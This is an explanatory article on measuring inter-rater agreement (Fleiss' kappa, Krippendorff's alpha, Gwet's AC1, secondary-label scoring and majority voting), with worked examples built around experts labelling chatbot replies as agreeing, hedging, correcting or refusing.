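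In the email results, the formula causes at least some of the downward pressure on kappa, because identical double labels score 1 when p is 1 but only 0.5 when p is 0.5. If both annotators chose the same two labels in the same order for a message, their agreement would be higher with secondary labels ignored. The message would then fall into the one of the four classes, containing 58 messages, that supposedly shows inconsistent use of the secondary label. Anyone who uses this breakdown should check the actual labels before retraining the annotators.

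One simple fix is to add up the smaller of the two experts' weights for each label, instead of multiplying the weights. If the primary label has a weight of p = 0.6 and the secondary label 0.4, identical double labels score 1, reversed ones score 0.8, and "hedging, then correction" against "hedging" alone scores 0.6. Researchers who use this score also have to recalculate chance agreement with it.

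### When any shared label counts

A more common approach is to count two experts as agreeing if they have any label in common. It is easy to explain, and it avoids penalising experts who put the same two labels in a different order. But it is very lenient, as a comparison of scoring rules shows:

| First adviser | Second adviser | Primary labels only | Split vote, p = 0.6 | Any shared label | Proportional overlap |
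|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Hedging | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedging, then correction | Hedging, then correction | 1 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedging, then correction | Correction, then hedging | 0 | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedging, then correction | Hedging | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Hedging, then correction | Correction | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Hedging, then correction | Uncritical agreement, then correction | 0 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.33 |

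(Proportional overlap is the number of labels the two advisers share, divided by the number of different labels they used between them.)

In the last row, one adviser thinks the chatbot mainly hedged and the other thinks it mainly endorsed a reckless plan. The lenient rule counts this as a full match, though most people would call it a disagreement.

The bigger problem is that two advisers who each give two labels will often share one by chance. Suppose both always pick two of the four categories at random. There are six possible pairs, and only one has no label in common with the first adviser's pair, so the advisers share at least one label five times in six. With six categories there are 15 possible pairs, six of which have no label in common with the first adviser's, and the advisers still share at least one label three times in five.

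Experts won't always use an optional secondary label, so the chance level depends on how often they do. The figures below assume that the categories are equally common and that both experts add secondary labels at the same rate.

| Replies that get a secondary label | Chance of a shared label, four categories | Chance of a shared label, six categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 17% |
| One in five | 35% | 24% |
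| Half | 52% | 36% |
| All | 83% | 60% |

An expert can therefore raise agreement by giving more secondary labels. Two experts who each give two of four labels to every reply would share at least one 83% of the time by chance. If they share one 90% of the time, their kappa is only 0.40, but researchers who used the chance level for single labels, 25%, would report 0.87. Secondary labels also raise agreement with the key, because an expert who guesses two categories has a 50% chance of including the intended one, up from 25% with one guess.

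Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, used the lenient rule and calculated chance agreement under the same rule. They labelled 23.6 billion web pages by twelve attributes, including subject and type of document, and allowed a secondary label because a page can be both a tutorial and a list of frequently asked questions. To choose an AI model for the labelling, they compared candidates with two stronger models. Their formula for chance agreement accounts for how often each annotator gives one or two labels and how often they use each label, and it treats the second label as drawn from those that remain after the first.

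In the examples that Hojel and colleagues break down, chance agreement ran from 55% to 91%, and at such levels kappa becomes erratic. When labelling the education level that a page requires, one model agreed with the reference models 96% of the time and had a kappa of 0.88. A smaller model agreed 98% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.79 because chance agreement was 91% rather than 72%. Hojel and colleagues suggest that chance agreement may be high because a few labels are very common or because the score is "too relaxed". They also tried proportional overlap, which reduced both the big swings and the cases where kappa and raw agreement ranked models differently. They still kept the lenient rule because it hadn't changed any decision once they averaged over the attributes, but a panel study with a single set of categories can't average in this way.

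### A version of Fleiss' kappa for several labels

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) treats each category as a separate yes/no question. For example, two raters agree about hedging if both selected it for a reply or neither did.

If five advisers all mark a reply as hedging and three of them also mark it as correction, all ten pairs of advisers agree about hedging. On correction, the three who selected it form three agreeing pairs and the two who didn't form one, so four of the ten pairs agree. All ten pairs agree that the reply is neither uncritical agreement nor a refusal. The level of agreement expected by chance for each category depends on how often the panel selected it. If advisers marked 30% of replies as corrections, two of them would agree by chance 58% of the time (0.3²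 + 0.7²).

The overall kappa is the sum of observed minus chance agreement across the categories, divided by the sum of one minus chance agreement. This works better than averaging a separate kappa for each category, because rare categories can produce bizarre values. Moons and Vandervieren reanalyse an older exercise in which 30 child psychiatrists diagnosed 27 cases, with three or four psychiatrists per case and up to three diagnoses each. Only one psychiatrist chose an eating disorder. Agreement on that category was 97%, yet its kappa was −0.26. Such a category has little influence on the overall kappa, and a category that nobody selects has none, so researchers can't inflate the result by adding unused categories.

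If everyone gives exactly one label, the result equals the ordinary Fleiss' kappa, so it suits a panel that reports Fleiss' kappa for its primary labels. But it gives two raters as much credit for both leaving a category out as for both selecting it. Moons and Vandervieren call this a philosophical premise and advise users to consider whether it fits their study. It seems reasonable for the advisers, since deciding that a reply is not a correction takes judgement. It is harder to defend with twenty diagnoses, because nobody would consider most of them for a given child.

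The method also ignores which label came first. The only method Moons and Vandervieren found for ordered lists is from 1980 and uses correlations between ranks. With four categories, the primary label gets rank 1, the secondary label gets rank 2, and the other two each get 3.5, the average of ranks 3 and 4. Two experts who choose the same two labels then have a correlation of 1 if their order matches and 0.78 if it is reversed. This is a sensible way to handle primary and secondary labels, but few readers will know it.

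The choice of method can noticeably change the result. For the same set of psychiatrists' diagnoses, the generalised Fleiss' kappa was 0.375, the rank method gave 0.34 and proportional overlap gave 0.27. A researcher who tried all three and reported only the highest would mislead readers, even if the calculations were correct.

### Does forcing a choice lower agreement?

The most direct comparison comes from research on emotions. For *SeedBERT*, Sampath, Lin and Morency (2023) showed 500 clips from YouTube film reviews to online annotators, five per clip. The annotators said whether the speaker expressed any emotion, which of six emotions was most present, and, if there were several, which ones. Kappa was 0.744 for whether there was any emotion, 0.710 for all the emotions present, and only 0.410 for the main emotion. The annotators seem to have agreed more about which emotions were present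 than about which was the main one.

The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. For the question about all emotions, Sampath and colleagues calculated a kappa for each emotion and averaged the six, the procedure that can go wrong with rare categories. The annotators also had to list emotions only if they saw more than one, so some of the agreement may come from clips for which several annotators listed nothing. However, splitting a question into yes/no parts can't explain the difference on its own, since Moons and Vandervieren proved that this leaves kappa unchanged for single labels if researchers pool the parts properly.

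Sampath and colleagues then asked annotators to label another 60 clips and highlight the words behind their choice of main emotion. In one clip, a reviewer said that a film's action scenes were "a lot better" than the "incoherent impossible to follow slop" in a typical Michael Bay film. Two annotators chose happiness and highlighted the praise. Two chose anger and one chose disgust, and all three highlighted the insult. Annotators who chose dissimilar emotions had usually focused on different words, but those who chose similar ones, like anger and disgust, often highlighted the same words.

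Secondary labels are likely to help more when experts focus on different parts of a reply than when they disagree about what a category covers. If one adviser responds to the chatbot's warning and another to its encouragement, each can record the other part as secondary. If both focus on "you may want to think about diversifying" but disagree about whether such a mild remark counts as a correction, a second label may only hide that the definition is unclear.

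Agreement can be low when experts must choose a single label. In a study of commercial documents, Rair and colleagues asked five procurement experts to put each sentence into one of four categories: efficiency, user experience and brand, obligation and safety, or no persuasive value. Fleiss' kappa was about 0.28, even though the experts had helped to develop the categories and had discussed their meaning, which would normally raise agreement.

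Each expert also labelled 62 sentences twice, and gave the same answer both times for 71% to 90% of them, depending on the expert. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they aren't directly comparable with kappa. But even if chance agreement had been as high as 50%, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that two experts agreed on only 64% of sentences, which is lower than the 71% for the least consistent expert. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect stable differences between experts rather than carelessness.

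The experts split most often between efficiency and user experience, the pair that the AI models most often applied together. They split between these two on 37.5% of the sentences that the models had labelled as giving a reason to buy, compared with about 15% to 17% for the other two pairs. This fits the idea that having to choose one category caused the disagreement, but it doesn't prove it, because the experts never labelled the same sentences with more than one category allowed. Rair and colleagues suggest either allowing several labels or writing a rule for choosing between them, and a rule might have raised agreement just as much.

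Forced choice can also distort comparisons between people and AI models. In an example from Guerdan and colleagues, people and a model judge whether text is toxic. If people tend to answer "no" when both answers seem reasonable, and the model tends to answer "yes", they will appear to disagree even if both would rate exactly the same answers as reasonable. The final version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. AI judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using every answer that raters considered reasonable. This result concerns the choice of an AI judge, not agreement among experts, but it matters to a panel study if the researchers plan to have a model label thousands more replies and to check it against the panel.

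### Fixing the scoring before the labels arrive

Researchers should choose the scoring rule before they see any labels, and report both a strict and a lenient result, each with its own chance level. For the advisers, the strict result would be the ordinary Fleiss' kappa for primary labels. The lenient one could count any shared label as agreement, or use proportional overlap to give less credit for partial matches. The plan should also state whether an expert who answers "none of these" can add a secondary label, though it makes little sense to allow this.

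To find the chance level for any of these rules, a computer scores every possible pair of answers in the study by the chosen rule, whichever adviser gave them and whichever reply they concern, and averages the scores. Moons and Vandervieren describe this method for proportional overlap. With five advisers and 48 replies there are 240 answers and 28,680 pairs, which take almost no time to score. The result reflects how common each category was and how freely the panel used secondary labels. The report should also give each adviser's rate of secondary labels, because one adviser who adds them to everything can make the whole panel seem to agree more than it does.

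Suppose the advisers agree on 60% of primary labels, with 25% agreement expected by chance, so the strict kappa is 0.47. They then add a secondary label to half of the replies, and 78% of pairs share at least one label. Chance agreement is now 52%, so the lenient kappa is 0.54. Raw agreement has risen by 18 percentage points, but secondary labels picked at random would have raised it by 14 points, to 74%, and left kappa at 0.47. Only the other four points suggest that the advisers noticed the same second category in a reply.

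## Calculating Fleiss' kappa from the primary labels

The strict result in the advisers' study is the ordinary Fleiss' kappa for primary labels, which you can calculate by hand for a small panel. The invented data here cover ten replies instead of 48 and leave out "none of these" to keep the arithmetic short. Five advisers label every reply, and the table shows how many chose each category.

| Reply | Intended category | Agrees uncritically | Hedges | Corrects | Refuses | Agreeing pairs, out of 10 |
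|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agrees | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | Agrees | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | Agrees | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | Hedges | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | Hedges | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | Hedges | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | Corrects | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | Corrects | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | Refuses | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | 15 | 16 | 11 | 8 | 64 of 100 |
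| Share of labels | | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.16 | |

The formulas need only a few symbols:

- N is the number of items (10), and n is the number of experts who label each item (5).
- xᵢⱼ is the number of experts who gave item i the label j. For reply 3, it is 3 for "agrees" and 2 for "hedges".
- pⱼ is category j's share of all the labels.
- Aᵢ is the agreement on item i, Aₒ is the observed agreement over all items, and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance.
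- Σ means "add up", over categories if the small letter is j and over items if it is i.

### Observed agreement

With two experts, researchers can count the items on which they agree. With five, some experts usually agree about an item while others don't. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), a survey of agreement measures, explain that the usual solution is to count agreeing pairs of experts. Five advisers form ten pairs, and the agreement on one reply is the share of those pairs that chose the same label:

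Aᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢⱼ(xᵢⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

For reply 2 this gives (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. Four of the five advisers chose the same label, but the fifth disagrees with all four, so only six of the ten pairs agree.

Observed agreement is the average over all items:

Aₒ = Σᵢ Aᵢ / N = 6.4 / 10 = 0.64

The version of the formula that Moons and Vandervieren give is faster to calculate in a spreadsheet. The squares of all the counts in the table add up to 178. Subtracting the number of labels (50) and dividing by Nn(n − 1), which is 200, again gives 0.64.

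### Chance agreement and kappa

To find chance agreement, imagine writing all 50 labels on slips of paper and putting them in a hat. Someone draws a slip, puts it back and draws again. The probability that both slips name the same category is the sum of the squared shares:

Aₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ² = 0.30² + 0.32² + 0.22² + 0.16² = 0.2664

The shares come from the advisers' labels, not the key. If the advisers had used one category for most of their labels, chance agreement would have been much higher, and the same observed agreement would have produced a lower kappa.

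Fleiss' kappa is then

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ) = (0.64 − 0.2664) / (1 − 0.2664) = 0.3736 / 0.7336 = 0.51

Kappa can also be negative, if experts agree less often than would be expected by chance. It can't fall far below zero in this study, because when five people choose among four categories, at least two must choose the same one. If the panel used the categories equally often, the lowest possible kappa would be −0.2.

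The chance agreement of 0.2664 is better understood as a baseline, the score expected from a panel that used the labels in the same proportions without reading the replies. It is not the proportion of agreements that were lucky. The five advisers who called reply 7 a correction presumably agreed because they read it and recognised a correction. A chapter in the statistician Kilem Gwet's handbook, *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, makes a similar point about Scott's pi, the older measure for two raters that Fleiss extended. Some agreements may be accidental, but certainly not all, and a table of labels doesn't show which.

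### Kappa for a single category

The same formula can also give a kappa for each category. Researchers merge all the other categories, so that every label is, for example, either "hedges" or "anything else", and count the agreeing pairs again. For "hedges", observed agreement is 0.64 and chance agreement is 0.32² + 0.68² = 0.5648, so kappa is (0.64 − 0.5648) / (1 − 0.5648), or 0.17. For "refuses", observed agreement is 0.94 and chance agreement is 0.16² + 0.84² = 0.7312, so kappa is 0.78.

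An equivalent formula is easier to interpret:

κⱼ = (Cⱼ − pⱼ) / (1 − pⱼ), where Cⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ(xᵢⱼ − 1) / [(n − 1) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ]

Cⱼ is the probability that, if one adviser has chosen category j for a reply, another adviser picked at random chose it too. For "hedges", Cⱼ is 28 / 64, or 44%. The advisers used that label 32% of the time overall, so knowing that one adviser chose it for a reply helps little in predicting what another will choose.

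| Category | Share of all labels | Chance that a second adviser also chose it | Kappa for the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees uncritically | 30% | 67% | 0.52 |
| Hedges | 32% | 44% | 0.17 |
| Corrects | 22% | 77% | 0.71 |
| Refuses | 16% | 81% | 0.78 |

The overall kappa is a weighted average of these four figures. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) gives each category's weight as pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), so common categories usually count for more than rare ones. "Hedges" has the largest weight, about 30% of the total, but the other three categories raise the average to 0.51. Someone who saw only that number might conclude that all the categories were moderately clear.

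In all 36 disagreeing pairs, one adviser chose "hedges". The other chose "agrees" in 20 pairs, "corrects" in ten and "refuses" in six. This also explains the mediocre kappa of 0.52 for "agrees". Each disagreement counts against both categories involved, so one badly defined category lowers the kappas of the categories it is confused with. Rewriting the definition of uncritical agreement could therefore be a waste of effort if the definition of hedging is at fault.

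Category kappas are based on even less data than the overall figure. Only two replies received any "refuses" labels, so its kappa of 0.78 is fragile.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculation doesn't use the intended categories shown in the table of replies, so kappa would be 0.51 whatever those categories were. It doesn't use secondary labels either, so the two advisers who called reply 3 hedging count as disagreeing with the other three even if they added "agrees" as a secondary label.

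The table also doesn't record who gave which label. Replies 2, 4 and 8 each had one dissenter. This could be the same person every time, perhaps someone who misunderstood the definitions, or three different people who each had a doubt about one reply. Researchers would respond differently to the two cases, but Fleiss' kappa is the same in both.

Finally, Fleiss' kappa counts all disagreements equally, however similar the two categories are. If one expert labels a reply as uncritical agreement, a second who labels it as hedging seems to disagree less than one who labels it as a refusal. Weighted versions of kappa can take this into account. Suppose a disagreement between "hedges" and either "agrees" or "corrects" counts as half a disagreement, and every other disagreement counts in full. The 36 disagreeing pairs then add up to 21, so observed disagreement is 0.21. The same weights reduce the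 disagreement expected by chance to 0.5672, and the weighted kappa is 1 − 0.21 / 0.5672, or 0.63.

So the result rises from 0.51 to 0.63 without any adviser changing a label. Half weights seem reasonable, but so would weights of a third or two thirds. Artstein and Poesio favour weighted measures for many language tasks, but warn that different weights give different values for the same data, which makes the result harder to interpret. Researchers who use weights in a panel study should fix them in advance and report the unweighted kappa as well.

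### Why Fleiss' kappa is really a version of Scott's pi

The formula is based on two older measures for pairs of raters, which calculate chance agreement differently. In an invented example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 remarks into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One person labels 40 remarks as statements and the other labels 30.

Cohen's kappa (1960) calculates chance agreement from each person's own label shares, which gives 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.54. Scott's pi (1955) pools the two people's labels first. Together they used "statement" 35% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545. Cohen's kappa is 0.348 and Scott's pi is 0.341.

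Fleiss also pooled the labels, so with only two raters his formula gives Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, as Gwet (2020) points out in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*. Fleiss still called his measure kappa, and the name has confused people ever since. Artstein and Poesio call it multi-π, and others call it K.

Pooling treats the experts as interchangeable. In *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (1971), Fleiss wanted a measure for cases in which different people rate different subjects. His example, as Banerjee and colleagues describe it, involved 30 patients, each diagnosed by six psychiatrists drawn at random from a pool of 43. Calculating each psychiatrist's rating habits separately would have made little sense for these data.

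The five advisers all label the same replies, so researchers could use a version of Cohen's kappa for several raters, often called Conger's kappa. It calculates chance agreement for each pair of advisers from how often each of them used each label, then averages the results. The ten-reply table doesn't show who gave which label, but its counts limit the possible values. If the advisers used the four labels as evenly as the counts allow, Conger's kappa would be 0.510. At the other extreme, if one adviser gave the "hedges" label to all seven replies that received it and another never used it, Conger's kappa would be 0.524.

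The second panel gets the higher score, although its members' labelling habits differ much more. Observed agreement is 0.64 in both cases, but people with different habits would agree less often by chance, so the same observed agreement produces a higher score. Some statisticians consider this a serious flaw in Cohen's approach. Others think pooling is inappropriate when raters use the labels in very different proportions.

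Artstein and Poesio argue that Fleiss' kappa can work even if the raters have different habits, and that the choice between pooled and separate shares depends on what chance agreement should mean. The pooled shares in Fleiss' kappa describe two arbitrary raters, while the separate shares in Conger's kappa describe the particular people in the study. On this reasoning, Fleiss' kappa suits a test of whether any competent adviser could apply the written definitions. Conger's kappa would be better if the same five advisers were going to label all the remaining data and nobody else would use the categories.

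Neither figure shows whether the advisers' habits differ. Banerjee and colleagues pass on advice from another statistician, Rebecca Zwick, to study such differences before calculating anything, because they may be more than random error. For five advisers, this takes one small table showing how often each used each label. If one adviser chose "hedges" seven times out of ten and another never did, readers should know that, whichever kappa the study reports.

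### Krippendorff's alpha and missing labels

*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) criticises the field's many rival coefficients and proposes Krippendorff's alpha as the standard. Alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Like Fleiss' kappa, it calculates chance from the pooled labels of all raters, so the two are almost the same for complete data in unordered categories.

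The small difference comes from the slips in the hat. Fleiss' formula puts the first slip back, so a label can match itself, which never happens when researchers compare two real advisers. Alpha leaves the first slip out. The chance of a match is then (15 × 14 + 16 × 15 + 11 × 10 + 8 × 7) / (50 × 49), or 0.2514, and alpha is

α = (0.64 − 0.2514) / (1 − 0.2514) = 0.519

With complete data, alpha equals Fleiss' kappa plus the gap between kappa and 1 divided by the number of labels. This adds 0.01 with 50 labels and would add about 0.002 with the 240 first labels in the full study. Gwet's handbook questions whether the correction has any demonstrated benefit and why it should raise a result from a small sample. Drawing slips without replacement is a reasonable answer, but the dispute makes almost no practical difference for a panel of this size.

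Missing labels matter much more. Standard software for Fleiss' kappa drops any item that one of the experts didn't label, while alpha is calculated from every item with at least two labels. Suppose one adviser accidentally skips reply 9 and the other four all call it a refusal. Fleiss' kappa for the remaining nine replies falls from 0.51 to 0.43, because the calculation has lost one of only three unanimous replies. Alpha falls only from 0.519 to 0.506. If the adviser had skipped reply 10 instead, kappa would have risen to 0.54.

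Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha on simulated ratings. With complete data, the two gave practically identical results in all 81 scenarios, which had between 50 and 200 items. They then deleted labels at random from three scenarios with 100 items each. When a tenth of the labels were missing, the average error in Fleiss' kappa was under 1%. When half were missing, Fleiss' kappa was about 26% too low in the two scenarios with five raters, while alpha stayed within 1% of the true value. The reason is that with half the labels missing, only about three items in a hundred would still have all five.

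These simulations covered labels that went missing by accident. If advisers skip replies because they find them hard to classify, the remaining labels will come disproportionately from easy cases, and alpha can't correct for that. This is another reason to offer "none of these" and to require an answer for every reply.

### Gwet's AC1

Gwet proposed a measure called AC1 because he thought that kappa was too sensitive to how common each category is. It uses the same observed agreement but a different chance agreement, which Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, sets out next to Fleiss' version:

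Aₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (k − 1), where k is the number of categories

For the ten replies, AC1's chance agreement is 0.7336 / 3 = 0.2445, and AC1 is (0.64 − 0.2445) / (1 − 0.2445) = 0.523. The result is close to Fleiss' kappa because the advisers used the four categories fairly evenly. In an example from Gwet's paper, where nine psychologists sorted 40 images of adolescents into five stages of physical development, Fleiss' kappa was 0.62 and AC1 was 0.63.

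Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1 diverge when one category dominates, because Fleiss' chance agreement rises towards 1 while Gwet's falls towards 0. Gwet presents this as an advantage in the handbook, and states a preference for AC1 in an earlier edition of the chapter. But suppose that two experts each label five replies out of 100 as refusals, with no overlap. They agree on 90 replies, so AC1 is 0.89, even though they agree on no refusals. Fleiss' kappa is −0.05, which is much more informative for researchers who want to know whether experts can recognise refusals.

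AC1 also depends on how many categories the form offers. If the form had included "none of these" and nobody had chosen it, k would be 5 instead of 4, and AC1 would rise from 0.523 to 0.559. Fleiss' kappa and alpha would stay the same. Gwet's handbook discusses this objection for a simpler coefficient that also depends on the number of categories, and calls adding dummy categories to raise a score malpractice. That is fair, but a panel may also have honest reasons for leaving a useful category empty.

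| Measure | How it calculates chance agreement | Chance agreement, ten replies | Result | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | Shares of all labels pooled | 0.266 | 0.509 | Standard software drops the item |
| Conger's kappa (Cohen's kappa for several raters) | Each expert's own shares | 0.243 to 0.265, depending on who gave which label | 0.510 to 0.524 | Standard software drops the item |
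| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled shares, but no label can match itself | 0.251 | 0.519 | Uses items with at least two labels |
| Gwet's AC1 | Falls as one category becomes dominant | 0.245 | 0.523 | Gwet's handbook uses items with at least one label |

All four results lie between 0.509 and 0.524, so the choice of measure hardly matters for these data. A study should still name the one it used, since "kappa" alone could refer to either of the first two. In a popular package for the statistical language R, a single setting switches from Fleiss' kappa to Conger's measure. The package's manual page, Gamer's *Fleiss' Kappa for m raters*, calls this setting "exact", which might wrongly suggest that the ordinary Fleiss' kappa is only an approximation. Another setting prints a kappa for each category, so a study should report those too. It should also publish the full grid of labels, with one row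 per reply and one column per adviser, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

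## Combining the experts' labels and comparing them with the intended categories

Fleiss' kappa doesn't use the intended categories, so it can't show whether the advisers saw in each reply what the researchers meant to write. The simplest check is the recovery rate, which is the share of individual primary labels that match the intended category. For the ten replies, it is 39 of 50, or 78%. Random guessing among four categories would give 25%.

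A confusion table shows where the advisers' labels differ from the categories the researchers intended. Each row is an intended category, and each column is a category the advisers chose.

| Intended category | Agrees | Hedges | Corrects | Refuses | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees uncritically (3 replies) | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Hedges (3 replies) | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Corrects (2 replies) | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
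| Refuses (2 replies) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 80% |
| Share of the column that matches the key | 80% | 63% | 82% | 100% | |

All 11 misses involve hedging, and six of them are confusions between hedging and uncritical agreement. The advisers chose another category five times when the intended label was "hedges", and chose "hedges" six times when another label was intended. They therefore used "hedges" 16 times, compared with 15 in the key, so comparing only the totals would make their labelling of the category look almost perfect.

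The rows show how often advisers recognise a hedging reply, and the columns show how often their "hedges" labels match the key. The column figures depend on the mix of replies in the sample. If the sample had contained ten times as many replies that agree uncritically, and the advisers had made mistakes at the same rate, only 23% of the "hedges" labels would have matched the key.

### Why a divided panel can match the key every time

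Researchers usually want one label per reply, and they most often use the majority label, the category that more than half of the panel chose. Each of the ten replies has a majority label, and all ten match the key, although the same 50 labels give a kappa of 0.51 and a recovery rate of 78%.

Reply 2 shows how this is possible. Four advisers chose "agrees" and one chose "hedges". The one dissenting label reduces the reply's matches with the key from five to four and its agreeing pairs from ten to six, but the majority label is still "agrees". Over all ten replies, both advisers matched the key in 60 of the 100 pairs, and both made the same mistake in four. In the other 36 pairs, one adviser matched the key and the other didn't, and each of these disagreements lowers kappa.

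Two people who each match the key 78% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will both match it on only 61% of replies. A mediocre kappa is therefore normal for a panel whose members are usually right. (There is a limit in the other direction too. By a theorem in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021), five raters whose pairs agree 64% of the time can't be right more than 84% of the time on average.)

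A majority does better than its members because it needs only three of the five to be right. If each adviser has an independent 78% chance of matching the key, the probabilities are:

- all five match: 0.78⁵ = 0.289
- exactly four match: 5 × 0.78⁴ × 0.22 = 0.407
- exactly three match: 10 × 0.78³ × 0.22² = 0.230

These add up to 0.926, so the majority would match the key on about 93% of replies and would get ten out of ten 46% of the time. Even a panel whose majority matched the key on only three quarters of replies would get ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the majority is nearly always right.

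The calculation also assumes that one adviser's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if this assumption fails, the majority stays wrong in any situation where a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right, however many people vote. By the paper's formula, a panel of n experts is worth n / [1 + (n − 1)γ] independent votes, where γ is the correlation between their votes. Five experts with a correlation of 0.3 are therefore worth about 2.3 independent ones.

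AI judges can make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have led to less than one such item in the whole test. Human experts also share some blind spots, though they may share fewer than language models do.

### Nine clinicians and 576 replies

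The study by Wu and colleagues allows the same comparison with far more data. They wanted to know whether training a language model on reactions that stem from one belief about the self would make it express that belief in other ways. This required a questionnaire whose answers clearly expressed particular beliefs. Theirs presents 96 everyday situations, each with six first-person replies, one for each of three negative beliefs (worthless, unlovable, incapable) and their positive counterparts (worthy, lovable, capable).

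Three psychiatrists, four psychiatry residents, a clinical psychologist and a clinical researcher then assigned all 576 replies to beliefs, working independently and without the key.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 79.5% (95% confidence interval 77.4% to 81.7%; chance 16.7%) |
| Lowest and highest recovery rate of any clinician | 66.0% and 97.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.619 (95% confidence interval 0.589 to 0.650) |
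| Replies for which a majority chose the intended belief | 539 of 576 (93.6%) |
| Judgements that confused two domains (worth, connection, competence) | 19.6% |
| Judgements that chose the opposite belief in the same domain | 0.91% |

The clinicians hardly ever mistook a belief for its direct opposite, such as worthless for worthy. Almost all their errors were about which domain a reply belonged to, and among the negative beliefs they confused worthless and unlovable most often. The trained models showed a similar pattern. After training on "unlovable" reactions, they chose "worthless" replies 13.7 percentage points more often, compared with an increase of 9.5 points for "unlovable" replies. The two beliefs may overlap, or the replies written for them may not be different enough.

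If the clinicians' errors had been independent, a recovery rate of 79.5% would have given a correct majority on at least about 98% of replies, leaving about 13 failures instead of the actual 37. The large differences in accuracy between clinicians don't explain the extra failures, because a panel with the same average but unequal members does slightly better in this calculation. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) reports similar results from simulations of votes that continue until one label leads by a set margin. Uneven accuracy changed the quality of the result by less than one percentage point, while correlated votes lowered it considerably.

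So the clinicians' errors must have clustered on certain replies. Wu and colleagues could learn more by reading those 37 replies than by recruiting a tenth clinician, because some may be badly written and others may express two beliefs at once.

The recovery rate may make the categories look slightly easier to recognise than they are. Each situation had exactly one reply per belief, so a clinician who saw all six together and noticed this could have placed some by elimination. The clinicians were also academic collaborators, and the paper's list of contributions suggests that they are among its authors. Finally, the replies were prepared test materials rather than free model output. A clinical expert drafted them, and two reviewers helped revise them over three rounds.

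### Majority, plurality and stricter rules

Majority voting is one of several ways to combine five labels into one. The methods differ mainly in how they treat replies on which the experts disagree.

| Rule | Replies that get a label, out of ten | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: the most common label wins | 10 | Two votes can beat three if the three are all different |
| Majority: at least three of five | 10 | A 3–2 split counts as much as 5–0 |
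| Supermajority: at least four of five | 6 | It removes difficult replies, including two of the three that hedge |
| Unanimity | 3 | One careless expert can veto a label, and no hedging reply survives |

Stricter rules give cleaner labels but may remove a whole category. If the researchers tested an AI judge only on replies that every expert labelled the same way, they would not find out whether the judge could recognise hedging.

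Definitions of a majority vary, so a study should state its rule. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) counts a label as the majority choice if at least half of the annotators assigned it. Under this rule, if a panel of four splits two against two, both labels qualify.

An odd number of experts doesn't prevent ties when there are more than two categories. Suppose two experts choose "hedges", two choose "corrects" and one chooses "agrees". A secondary label of "hedges" from the fifth expert could break the tie. This seems better than tossing a coin, but it gives more influence to experts who use secondary labels freely. It may also hide the most useful fact about the reply, that it both hedges and corrects. Researchers who break ties this way should decide to do so beforehand and report how many labels it settled.

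Another option is to let the experts discuss the replies they disagreed on. They may notice a sentence that someone had missed, but they may also defer to the most senior or confident person. Either way, researchers should calculate kappa and the recovery rate from the labels the experts gave before the discussion.

In adjudication, another expert settles the disagreements. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, 32 annotators coded papers in pairs, and a third reviewer decided when a pair disagreed. The survey reports that agreement before this step was 89.8%, with a kappa of 0.867, for its main group of categories. It discounts the kappa of 1.00 for fifteen other fields because annotators filled them in by consensus.

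In adjudication, one person decides the labels for the hardest items. If the study has a key, that person must not know it. A researcher who settled every dispute by recalling what the reply was supposed to show would bring the final labels closer to the key without learning anything about the categories.

For the advisers' study, it is probably best to give each reply the label that a majority of the experts chose, and to leave ties unlabelled but count them. The panel is meant to show where the categories are unclear, and forcing a label onto every reply would hide some of that.

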